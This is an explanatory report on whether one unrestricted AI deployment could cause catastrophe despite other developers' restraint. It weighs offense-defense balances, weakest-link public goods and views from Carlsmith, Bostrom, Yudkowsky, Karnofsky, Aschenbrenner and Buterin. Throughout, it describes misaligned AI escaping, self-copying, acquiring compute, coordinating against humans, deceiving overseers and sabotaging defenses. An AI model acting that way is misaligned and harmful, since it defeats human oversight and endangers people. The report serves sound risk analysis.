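# Whether one unrestricted AI deployment is enough for catastrophe when other developers show restraint

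## What it means for one deployment to be enough

A small number of companies and governments can build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of them limit what their systems can do or who may use them, for safety, and others may choose not to. Researchers disagree about what would happen if most developers set such limits and one did not. Some think that a single careless or hostile deployment could cause a catastrophe despite everyone else's caution. Others expect the careful majority to stop the offender, using its own AI systems and with governments' support. A third view is that the outcome depends on whether the careful majority has AI that is both trustworthy and good enough to compete.

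Suppose twenty developers can each build an AI system that could do enormous harm. Nineteen hold back by leaving out the dangerous abilities, keeping the system in the laboratory, or letting it act only under supervision. The twentieth deploys its system with none of these limits, perhaps because it is in a hurry, somebody made a mistake, or its owners want to cause harm. The other nineteen still have staff, money, computers and AI systems of their own.

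*Restraint* is a developer's choice to limit an AI system's capabilities, autonomy or uses for safety. The twentieth developer, through recklessness, error or malice, has released an *unrestricted system*, a highly capable AI system that operates without such limits. The *restrained actors* are the other nineteen developers and the governments and other bodies that would have to respond.

*Catastrophe* here means the permanent disempowerment or death of nearly all humans. An engineered disease that killed a million people would be a disaster but would fall far short of that. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes a similar distinction. One premise is that AI systems seeking power will do more than a trillion dollars of damage. A separate premise is that this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and someone can accept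 the first premise and reject the second.

An unrestricted system may do harm because its owner tells it to. It may also be *misaligned*, meaning disposed to pursue aims that its developers and users did not intend, including gaining power over people. A misaligned system could cause a catastrophe even if no person wants one, and it may work against the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

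Carlsmith uses *correction* to mean noticing that an AI system is seeking power in unintended ways and stopping it. This is sometimes easy, as when a laboratory sees that its system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It is much harder once a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. *Containment* is the part of correction that stops a system from spreading or acting further, even if copies survive.

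Carlsmith counts a system as deployed once it leaves the laboratory for a position of real influence, and he allows that it might get there by breaking out. A developer who intends restraint can therefore still end up being the one whose system is deployed.

### Three readings of "enough"

People who argue over whether one deployment is enough are sometimes defending different claims.

Taken literally, the claim is that the unrestricted system causes the catastrophe itself, whatever the restrained actors do next. This is a demanding claim because it requires either an attack with no effective response or a system so far ahead that all its opponents together cannot match it.

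A weaker claim is that a reckless deployment causes catastrophe only if nobody corrects the system for a long time. The system starts with little, perhaps some stolen computing power and money, and builds from there. Carlsmith points out that a system trying to increase its abilities may need more computing resources, more data, and trial and error that has to wait for real-world results. All of this takes time, and somebody may notice.

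The deployment may also do little direct damage but lead the other nineteen developers to abandon restraint. If the twentieth developer's customers win contracts, elections or wars, the nineteen come under pressure to drop their limits. Carlsmith describes a feedback loop in which each competitor accepts more risk to keep up, which pushes the rest to accept still more or leave the race. The eventual harm might come from many systems at once, with no single one as its cause. In that case, the first deployment was enough to end restraint, and the harm followed from the loss of restraint. Carlsmith does not treat this as inevitable. Drug companies also compete to be first, and he suggests that regulation, liability and market forces may have kept them from repeatedly lowering their safety standards to compete.

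Evidence can weigh heavily against one of these claims and be irrelevant to another. For example, quick detection of rogue systems is a good answer to the fear that they will grow slowly and unnoticed, but it does little to address the worry that nineteen careful companies are losing their customers.

### Capability relative to opposition

Carlsmith argues that whether a bid for power succeeds depends on the strength of the constraints and opposition the system meets, as well as on its absolute ability. He expects a world with such systems in it to be better than the world of 2021 at detecting and resisting them, partly because the defenders will have AI too. Outperforming the best individual workers is also a lower bar than outperforming the best human organizations equipped with the best technology. A system that could have seized power in the world of 2021 might fail against nineteen developers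 with systems almost as good. But a fairly modest system might succeed if the nineteen had restrained themselves so thoroughly that they had no means of countering it.

*The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture from the Australian Treasury, expresses the same dependence as a formula. The probability of extinction rises with A, the world's stock of dangerous capability, and falls with D, its stock of defensive capacity. Policy can limit the growth of A or add to D. In the case of the twenty developers, the nineteen keep A lower by showing restraint, but this doesn't reduce the part of A that the twentieth controls. The nineteen can counter that part only by adding to D.

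How much defense the restrained developers need depends on the *offense-defense balance*, the ratio of the resources needed to stop an attack to the resources needed to mount it. Suppose twenty developers have equal resources, nineteen pool theirs for defense, and the twentieth puts all of its own into an attack. The nineteen have enough to stop the attack if doing so takes five times the attacker's resources, but not if it takes fifty times, even though they are the large majority.

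Real offense-defense balances are more complicated than a single ratio. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) mentions the military rule of thumb that an invader needs three times the defender's force, and notes that in computer security people commonly believe the attacker has the advantage. He also finds that people use the term "offense-defense balance" for different things, including money spent, damage done, the temptation to strike first and inconvenience, and he doubts that a single balance is worth defining. Even the money is hard to estimate, since figures for the cost of an offensive cyber operation vary by six orders of magnitude. The ratio may also change as both sides spend more.

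The same AI system can also favor attack in one field and defense in another, according to Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*. They also think attackers often have the easier job, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. An attacker who can choose the field will presumably choose the one where defense is hardest, so it offers little reassurance if AI favors defense on average.

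The outcome depends on how much each side values winning as well as on its costs, and the two sides may value winning differently. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, an economics paper about computer systems, includes a short model in which the chance that a defense holds depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. Each side compares the cost of a unit of effort with what it stands to gain. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. Humanity ought to have a very low ratio because its survival is at stake, but a misaligned system that expects its opponents to shut it down might have a low one too.

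### Minimum, sum and maximum

Behind the disagreement is an older question in economics, about how separate people's efforts combine into a *public good*, something everybody enjoys whether or not they helped to pay for it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer took this up in 1983 with a story about an island called Anarchia, which Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells. Anarchia lies low in the sea, and each inhabitant builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. When the water rises it comes in over the lowest dike and floods the whole island. Everyone therefore gets exactly as much protection as the least diligent islander has built. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes this rule as

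X = min xᵢ

where xᵢ is what islander i contributes and X is the protection that all of them receive. Under the ordinary rule for public goods, X is instead the sum of the contributions. Under what Hirshleifer called the best-shot rule, X is the largest single contribution. Varian pictures all three as the defenses of a city. There may be one wall whose strength grows with the total work of its builders, or one wall of uneven height that is only as good as its lowest point, or several walls of which only the highest matters.

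People who think one reckless developer is enough for catastrophe treat AI safety as a minimum, or *weakest-link problem*, in which the least careful actor sets everyone's safety. In the same way, land protected by twenty dikes will flood if one is missing, however high the other nineteen are. People who think the restrained actors can cope treat safety as closer to a maximum or a sum. It is a maximum, or *best-shot problem*, if one very capable protector can stop the unrestricted system on everyone's behalf, and a sum if the defenders have to pool their strength.

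The effect of AI spreading to more developers depends on which rule applies. Varian shows that when participants differ in how difficult they find it to make an effort, each added participant makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on the sum of their efforts, and less reliable if it depends on the smallest effort.

The minimum view also bears on whether restraint lasts. In Varian's version of the weakest-link case, each participant matches the lowest effort anyone makes, because any effort beyond that is wasted. If one of twenty AI developers drops its limits, the other nineteen are making sacrifices for limits that protect nobody. So anyone who holds the pure minimum view has a reason to expect restraint to break down, even among developers who would rather keep it.

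On Anarchia, the matching can work in the islanders' favor because nobody profits from having the lowest dike. Brooks reproduces a textbook version with two players, where each pays 1 to contribute and each receives 2 if both do. Both contributing is then stable, because a player who backs out ends with 0 instead of 1. But a developer may gain customers or power by dropping its restraint. If the player who backs out also gets a private prize worth more than 1, both contributing is no longer stable.

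When defense depends on the maximum or the sum of everyone's efforts, each defender has a reason to leave the work to others. In Varian's model, only the participant with the most to gain relative to its costs makes any effort under either rule, and the others free ride. Nineteen capable defenders could end up supplying only as much defense as one. So even if the restrained actors could build what they need to stop an unrestricted system, they may not build it.

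Brooks's more basic objection to the island story is that an islander with a lazy neighbor can build a dike around his own land. In his example of a square island split between two people, the islander would dike three lengths of the square's side instead of two, so protection would cost half as much again but no longer depend on the neighbor. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how closely AI resembles this case. A government can harden its own computers whatever the twentieth developer does, but it is less clear what similar barrier could protect it from a new disease.

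*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies all three rules to AI safety. Shared safety standards need broad participation, since developers may otherwise move to wherever the rules are lightest. Monitoring follows the weakest-link rule, because unsafe development anywhere could put everyone at risk, much as a disease can start in one place and cross borders. The maximum, or best-shot, rule applies to technical breakthroughs, such as better methods for proving that software behaves as intended, which everyone could then adopt. But the twentieth developer may decline to adopt them, so a breakthrough is enough only if it also protects people from systems built without it.

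Both rules probably apply, at different stages. Preventing every unrestricted deployment is a weakest-link task, while responding to one depends on the best defense or the combined defenses. The open question is how often the response fails.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below are invented. They show how the assumptions interact and are not estimates of anything.

If each of the twenty developers has an independent 5% chance of making an unrestricted deployment, the chance that all twenty hold back is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. That leaves about a 64% chance of at least one unrestricted deployment. If safety is a pure minimum, meaning that the least restrained developer alone determines it, the chance of catastrophe is also about 64%.

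If the restrained actors contain each unrestricted system with 90% probability, again independently, and every failure of containment ends in catastrophe, then each developer carries a risk of 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. The chance of catastrophe across all twenty is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, down from 64%. But developers keep building new systems. After five generations, or 100 systems, the cumulative chance of catastrophe is about 39%, and with enough generations it approaches certainty. Better containment only slows this increase. At 99% containment, the chance reaches 39% after about 1,000 systems.

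The long-run risk is very different if there is a 10% chance that the world cannot be defended at all, perhaps because some attack has no counter, and defense otherwise always works. The first unrestricted deployment still has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, but the total risk can never exceed 10%, however many deployments follow.

| Chances of an unrestricted deployment | At least one occurs | Catastrophe, if containment failures are independent | Catastrophe, if they share one cause |
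|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 9.5% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% | 9.9% |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 92% | 10% |

Two people can agree that defenders would contain nine in ten unrestricted systems and still disagree sharply about whether one reckless developer will eventually be enough for catastrophe, because the answer also depends on whether containment failures share a cause.

How much we can learn from containing one unrestricted system depends on whether failures are independent. If they are, the eleventh system is as dangerous as the first, even after ten successful containments. If failures instead share one cause, a single success proves that the world is defensible, and the risk drops to zero. Neither extreme is realistic, partly because AI systems keep improving, and containing a weak one may be little evidence that a strong one can be contained.

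The 5% chances may not be independent either. Carlsmith notes that the safety of different developers' systems can be correlated even if the developers don't coordinate, for instance because the technical problem is easy or hard for all of them. In the extreme case, where all twenty hold back or all twenty fail, the chance of any unrestricted deployment falls from 64% to 5%, but if one occurred, there would be no restrained developers left to respond.

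## The view that one reckless deployer is enough

People who think one reckless developer is enough can grant that the other nineteen are careful, rich and equipped with AI of their own. Their case has four premises:

1. When many actors can build or obtain a highly capable AI system, one of them will eventually deploy it without restraint.
2. That system can gain a *decisive advantage*, meaning a lead in power large enough to overcome all opposition combined, or it can launch an irreversible attack before anyone responds.
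3. At least one route to catastrophe favors the attacker.
4. Nobody can undo a single loss, so humanity would get no chance to learn from it.

Different authors emphasize different premises. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has done most to develop the ideas that somebody will always act and that some technologies favor attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, put more weight on decisive advantage and the lack of a second chance.

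### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a nuclear bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These are hard and expensive to make, so only a few states have ever had a bomb. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks what would have happened if one could have been made from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

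He calls this scenario "easy nukes" and doubts that Szilard could have kept the secret. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. If the American government had banned nuclear physics, students shut out of their field would have started guessing why, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery themselves. Governments might have tried to confiscate glass and batteries after a few cities had been destroyed, but by then some people would have hidden a supply.

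The danger comes from what Bostrom calls the *apocalyptic residual*, the people who would destroy civilization even if they would suffer badly for it themselves. Their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, delusion, or just wanting to see what happens. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people today. Deterrence does not work on them because it relies on fear of punishment, and some would go ahead even if they were certain to get caught. Ordinary policing also fails because it misses many crimes until after they happen, and a state would have to stop practically every attempt in advance.

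Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world where states have limited power to prevent crimes, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives.

Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of would-be destroyers, might cut the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization with a new technology, and he treats each order of magnitude (one to ten, ten to a hundred and so on) as about equally likely. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed lies between the old total and half of it. That interval spans about 0.3 orders of magnitude (log₁₀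 2). If the plausible range spans three orders of magnitude, the risk falls by about 10%, and if it spans six, by about 5%.

Bostrom thinks one actor's extra caution does almost nothing against such a technology. Caution can do more against accidents. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute. A more careful developer might catch a mistake like that, but Bostrom points out that this helps only if less careful developers don't rush in afterwards.

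The argument needs adjusting for AI, because far fewer people can build a frontier AI system than can buy a battery. If one person in a million would use such a system to destroy civilization, the chance that a group of people who each control one includes such a person is about 0.002% for a group of twenty and about 63% for a group of a million. Malice is therefore a weak reason to expect an unrestricted deployment while only a few developers have these systems, but a much stronger one if developers publish their models' parameters or thieves steal them.

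Until then, the better reasons to expect a reckless deployer are competition and error. Bostrom imagines that the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the atomic bomb, had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that they needed ten more years of study to be sure. They might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first, even though none of them belonged to the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

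The devastation in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario also takes more than one actor. Hundreds of people each destroy a city, since a single person would struggle to carry bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught. A single group is enough in his "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, where five semi-skilled people work for a year to make a biological agent that kills billions from one release. He thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years in such a world, since groups like Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda have already sought biological weapons.

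Even then, Bostrom's threshold for devastation is much lower than catastrophe. It requires the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world's output for over a decade. An attack that killed 1.2 billion people would meet it and leave nearly seven billion alive. Bostrom also defines a stricter version of the hypothesis that involves extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's future, but he sets it aside. He considers even the version with the lower threshold an open question, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

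### Yudkowsky and Soares on a system that escapes

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about *superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* defines as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. The institute expects superintelligence to follow quickly once AI systems are as general as people. The book's argument does not depend on a malicious owner or any particular weapon.

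According to the authors' online summary, *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, the first part of the book argues that more intelligent systems will increasingly pursue ends of their own, which will differ at least slightly from anything people intended. The authors think that even small differences would lead a superintelligence to prefer a world without humans. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, identifies two further explicit premises, that a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to and that every existing plan to prevent this is doomed.

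The second part tells a story in which a company called Galvanic trains a reasoning model called Sable, which escapes, expands its resources and brings about human extinction. Sable has some abilities that current systems lack, such as reasoning in strings of numbers instead of words and working as a single mind across hundreds of thousands of processors. Those abilities may not be essential to the plot. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a video retelling in which Sable reasons in text and runs as many separate copies, much like a scaled-up version of current models. The video's makers believe that a scenario can be risky without a major change in how AI systems work.

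In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the story as one of many routes to the same end, so their case does not rest on its details either. They invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. They find that optimistic stories tend to feature an AI that is unrealistically powerless or unrealistically easy to align, meaning easy to give the aims its makers intend.

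The authors made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge, though not careful enough, which they consider realistic. Their claim is therefore broader than that one reckless developer is enough. They think anyone who builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods will cause a catastrophe, whatever precautions they take. According to The Decoder, Yudkowsky told the New York Times that OpenAI's management is noticeably worse than the rest of the industry and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, and that "None of this makes a difference". On this view, a developer shows real restraint only by not building a superintelligence.

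If nineteen developers refuse to build an unrestricted AI, the twentieth still can. Yudkowsky proposes law as the answer in his April 2026 essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which opens by observing that government ultimately rests on force. A developer that ignores the others' promises would find it much harder to ignore a state willing to shut it down.

### The hope that AI systems will check one another

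Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that a balance of power may not prevent an AI takeover, even if many companies and governments have powerful AI. There may never be a balance, since one system could make a breakthrough and use its head start to dominate the others. If several comparable systems do exist, they could cooperate and leave humans out, perhaps by jointly building a successor that serves all their goals.

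In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) explains why he would not expect such a bargain to protect people. He assumes that superintelligent systems could negotiate an agreement close to Pareto efficiency, where no party could do better without another doing worse. He argues that if none of the systems cared about humans, they would not agree to leave the Earth and its sunlight to humans, because they would give up resources and none of them would benefit. He compares the hope that rival systems will keep each other in check to the hope that several poisons will neutralize each other.

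This reply holds only if none of the systems cares about people. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that coordinating AIs would leave nothing for humans unless one of them already cared about us. They consider it very unlikely that anyone will soon know how to build such a system. Someone who thinks it likely can accept everything they say about bargaining and still expect the nineteen to have a powerful ally.

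Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, answers the balance-of-power objection without assuming superintelligence. In his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he supposes that AI systems are about as capable as skilled humans working remotely. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, the computers that trained the first one could, on the estimates he uses, run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That would be over a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on the same hardware.

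Karnofsky argues that spreading AI systems among many owners does not help if the systems collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate. The danger then depends on the AIs' total number and resources compared with those of humans. If the nineteen developers' systems would side with the twentieth's, every system the nineteen deploy adds to the attacking force.

Karnofsky reaches this conclusion by assuming that people consistently build AI systems that coordinate against humanity. That assumption is in dispute when nineteen developers are careful and one is reckless. If the nineteen careful developers' systems are loyal, each developer could run hundreds of millions of copies in defense, and these would outnumber the reckless developer's copies. His reply therefore shows that a balance of power fails if the systems are disloyal, but not that one disloyal system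 can defeat nineteen loyal ones.

He also thinks that moving slowly and creating few AI systems is in many ways more dangerous, because a single rogue system could copy itself with little competition for server space. If nineteen of twenty developers kept their systems switched off, the twentieth's system would have more computers to occupy.

### No second attempt

The premise that nobody can undo a loss is true by definition for catastrophe as this report defines it. It matters because engineers normally make things reliable by letting them fail and then fixing them. Yudkowsky's essay on irretrievability uses the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along most of its borders after the First World War. The French left a gap at the Ardennes forest, which they expected to delay a German army by at least three days and probably a week, long enough to bring up troops.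 In 1940 the Germans got through too quickly for that, and France fell without a chance to correct the mistake by extending the forts.

The strength of the rest of the line made little difference, much as on Hirshleifer's island of dikes. Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with another mistake, thinking that a war allows many attempts because it consists of many battles. A country that can recover from losing a battle may not recover from losing the war. Similarly, the nineteen might catch dozens of misbehaving AI systems and still have only one chance against the first that can kill everyone.

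A failure can disable the means of recovering from it. In 1982 engineers sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to fix a problem with its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. A government that relied on AI to detect rogue systems could face a similar problem if the detector were faulty.

France did recover, in 1944, because its allies had not fallen. The comparison therefore holds for AI only if the unrestricted system defeats everyone, and the main dispute is whether it could. Irreversibility makes failure worse and removes the chance to learn from it, but does not make the first failure any more likely.

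Yudkowsky would reply that defenders are likely to fail at anything this difficult without practice. They can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and a stronger system may behave differently once it can tell that it would win. One commenter on his essay objected that experience with weaker systems will apply to stronger ones to some extent, and that the essay gives no way to estimate how much.

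Yudkowsky also doubts that defenses will be ready on time. In July 2025 he commented on Daniel Kokotajlo's forum post *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, which linked to an essay by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin in favor of defensive technology. Yudkowsky had not read the essay and was responding to the more general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI if AI improves gradually. People had reportedly developed delusions through long conversations with chatbots, and he asked where he could find the AI that would talk them out of it, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even Covid-19 had not led governments to shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defenses.

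The incentives in these examples were weak, since nobody stood to make much money from an AI that treats delusions and the harm was far too small to alarm a government. A threat to everyone's survival might produce a bigger effort, but Bostrom is doubtful because the United States and the Soviet Union lived with the threat of nuclear annihilation for decades and achieved only limited disarmament. He adds that a new danger may leave only days or hours between the first clear warning and when defenses must be in place. Varian's result about free riding is another reason for concern, because each of nineteen capable defenders may wait for another to act.

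### A strong version and a weaker one

The claim that one deployment is enough has two versions. In the strong version, the unrestricted system is a superintelligence that beats any opposition. In the weaker version, the system may be no more capable than its rivals, but it can use some technology that heavily favors attack.

A simple model shows the difference. Let *r* be the offense-defense balance when both sides are equally capable. Let *m* be the attacker's capability multiplier, so *m* = 10 means the attacker gets ten times as much from each dollar or computer as the defenders do. The defenders can stop the attack if they have at least *r* × *m* times the attacker's resources. If twenty developers have equal resources and nineteen pool everything, those nineteen have 19 times what the twentieth has. The values below are invented.

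| Case | *r* | *m* | Multiple of attacker's resources needed | Do the nineteen hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large capability gap, technology favors defense | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | No |
| No capability gap, technology strongly favors attack | 50 | 1 | 50 | No |
| Inferior attacker, technology strongly favors attack | 50 | 0.5 | 25 | No |
| Small gap, technology mildly favors attack | 3 | 2 | 6 | Yes |

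The strong version requires a large *m* but can hold for almost any *r*, since a large enough gap would make up for a defender's advantage in biology or computer security. Its proponents have to show that one system will get far ahead of all the others and stay there long enough to act. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, fears that six months might be long enough if AI is improving very fast.

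The weaker version requires a large *r* in at least one field, but not a capability gap. It also requires that the attack reach nearly everyone and finish before the defenders lower *r*. It therefore depends on facts about particular weapons and defenses, and advances in biology or computer security could prove it wrong.

The model favors the attacker in one respect, because it assumes that the twentieth developer has as many resources as each of the others. A system that has escaped with a little stolen computing power might face defenders with ten thousand times as much. Until the system had grown, *r* × *m* would then have to exceed ten thousand. Treating capability as a multiplier may also be wrong. No amount of skill will let a system send commands over the internet to an offline computer, although a clever system might persuade somebody to connect that computer.

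### From one possible attack to certain defeat

Critics argue that people who hold this view are too quick to infer from the existence of an attack that it would succeed everywhere. A disease might kill most people in one country but far fewer in another that had prepared for it. Intruders might take over thousands of computers without getting into the ones that control weapons. To disempower nearly all humans permanently, an attacker has to defeat even the best-defended people and keep succeeding as survivors adapt. Buterin's essay makes this sort of objection to the plan in *AI 2027*.

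Holders of the strong version reply that a superior planner will find routes critics have not listed. Abram Demski, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, argues that whatever method a misaligned superintelligence chose would probably be better than any specific plan people could come up with. If so, showing that one plan would fail is weak evidence that the superintelligence's actual plan would fail. Kokotajlo concedes that a rival AI company with a trustworthy superintelligence could defeat any particular strategy, such as a bioweapon, if it prepared carefully. He still fears that a system months ahead would think of something the defenders had missed, or sabotage their countermeasures.

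People can reasonably predict a result without knowing how it will come about. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat them. But that prediction depends on both sides starting with equal pieces. A grandmaster who starts with only a king and three pawns will probably lose to the beginner, and an escaped AI system may start with a comparable handicap. How large a handicap superior planning can overcome is an empirical question, and pointing to unknown strategies does not answer it.

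The reply also makes the view hard to test. If people who hold it stay just as confident when one route is closed, because they think another must exist, then no list of defenses could persuade them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, make this complaint in the title of their critique, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Evidence can still bear on one part of the strong version, the size of the capability gap. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post suspects that arguments about how an AI would attack are really about whether superintelligence will be that much smarter than people.

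Someone who holds only the weaker version cannot appeal to unknown strategies in the same way. A system no smarter than its rivals is no better at finding attacks, so it depends on ones that defenders could also discover. Each attack the defenders find and block makes it less likely that a single reckless deployment will be enough for catastrophe.

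## The view that restrained actors can stop an unrestricted system

People who expect the restrained actors to win can accept that somebody will eventually deploy an unrestricted system, but they doubt it would get far. Governments and the other nineteen developers could notice it, cut off its computers and money, and outcompete it with far greater computing power, wealth, legal authority and armed force.

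### Rivals that keep each other in check

Open Philanthropy asked Leopold Aschenbrenner to review Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. In his review, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), he argues that correcting such AI would be much easier than Carlsmith supposes. He describes society as a collection of "depraved agents" who restrain each other by competing. He considers China misaligned and probably power-seeking, yet it has not taken over the world, despite having the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He adds that Amazon's aims also differ from humanity's, but society still directs it toward roughly useful ends.

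Aschenbrenner expects others to stop a misaligned AI, because it would appear in a world already full of capable AI systems. Some would specialize in computer security, and he thinks people could fairly easily direct one system to fight another. A takeover would also have to overcome every large military, and the United States and China both have strong reasons to build military AI that resists the other's. He concedes that if somebody in a garage could suddenly build such a system in a world like 2021's, "we are doomed".

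In replies he added to the review, Carlsmith points out that humans also keep each other in check, but chimpanzees have still lost out to humans. Competition among AI systems protects people only if people, or systems that work for them, remain competitive. He also doubts that a misaligned system would make a reliable soldier. Its owners would have to give it more freedom and resources to help it win, and it might use them for its own ends. Like Karnofsky's argument, these replies have less force if the other nineteen developers' systems are loyal.

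Aschenbrenner emphasizes that AI runs on physical computers, so a navy could intercept chip shipments and missiles could destroy data centers. He assumes that a system would need a large share of the world's computing power to take over, and sees no reason why anyone would let it have that much.

Carlsmith agrees that monitoring hardware is useful, but notes that a trained system might not need a large share of the world's hardware to develop a biological weapon, for example. It could rent computers, break into them or persuade people to supply them. Governments might be unsure that anything was wrong, or decide that intervening wasn't worth it. Seizing hardware therefore looks most promising against a developer that openly runs its system in a few large data centers, and much less promising against a system that has escaped.

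Aschenbrenner thinks governments would be willing to act against a rogue AI system because they are usually too cautious about new technology. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over very rare side effects, and no country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately infected vaccinated volunteers, although he thinks such trials could have brought vaccines forward by at least six months. Carlsmith and Yudkowsky both give the same counterexample, which is research that makes viruses more dangerous. Because vaccines are a defense, the vaccine examples also suggest that cautious governments might shut down a rogue AI system quickly but take too long to approve the tools for fighting it.

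Aschenbrenner thinks people could still lose if many AI systems deceived them in the same way for years, or if one system's abilities grew extremely fast. Assuming that misaligned systems had already done over a trillion dollars of damage, he put the chance that they would go on to disempower nearly everyone at about 20%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%. His estimate of the overall risk by 2070, using Carlsmith's timelines, was about 1.3%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. His greater confidence that people would correct the problem accounts for only a factor of two in that gap. Most of the rest comes from his doubt that losing power to AI would be so bad, which doesn't affect whether people could prevent it.

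### Defenses that do not stand still

In one ending of the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, an AI called Consensus-1 kills everyone. The AI spends about three months covering land with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same. Yet it also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to equip buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters against disease.

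Buterin expects such a war to harm people, but he argues that defenders can achieve a lot without a clean victory, because a high chance that an attack will partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. Deterrence only works on an attacker with something to lose. Consensus-1 has a comfortable position to protect, but an escaped system that expects people to delete it may lose nothing by attacking. Deterrence also wouldn't work on an owner from Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Against these attackers, the defenses have to be good enough to leave survivors who can recover and fight back.

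Buterin's defenses depend on three conditions:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and the attacking AI does not control them all.
2. The attacker cannot hack every country's or city's defenses and disable them at once.
3. The attacker does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to mount a defense.

He thinks the first could go either way, because governments might all come to depend on one supplier, such as the data company Palantir, or they might choose locally developed and open-source technology. He is more hopeful than most people about the other two, because he expects software to become much more secure and thinks personal AI assistants could help people resist manipulation.

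All three conditions become harder to meet as power concentrates. Buterin therefore criticizes the plan of helping one well-meaning developer get far ahead, since nobody could resist its system if it turned out to be misaligned. He would still like superintelligence to arrive later, to allow more time to prepare. The nineteen could follow both parts of this advice by slowing down together while staying close enough to the frontier to respond.

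He also wants defenders to "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. Hunting down every threat might require a dominant power with universal surveillance, and a powerful AI could seize that power's systems and attack with them. Defenses such as air filters and secure software are much harder to turn against the people they protect.

Kokotajlo also prefers defenses where they are available, but he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they cannot put everyone in body armor. He thinks superintelligence is a threat of this kind. The world might tolerate misaligned systems weaker than the best ones, but the most powerful systems have to be trustworthy. This is a problem for Buterin's view if the twentieth developer leads the field. If that developer is slightly behind, defenses could limit the damage while stronger systems track the offender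 down.

Another objection is that the defenses might be built by the same AI systems they are meant to stop. Abram Demski, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, notes that in *AI 2027* all the best AI systems belong to one coalition, which could fail to produce any defense that threatened its plans, or produce a poor version. Tom Davidson, another commenter, suggests that developers ask an AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own fifty, and treat any excellent idea missing from the AI's list as a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubts that this would prove anything, because experts disagree about priorities and a system could fund every defense except the ones that would stop it.

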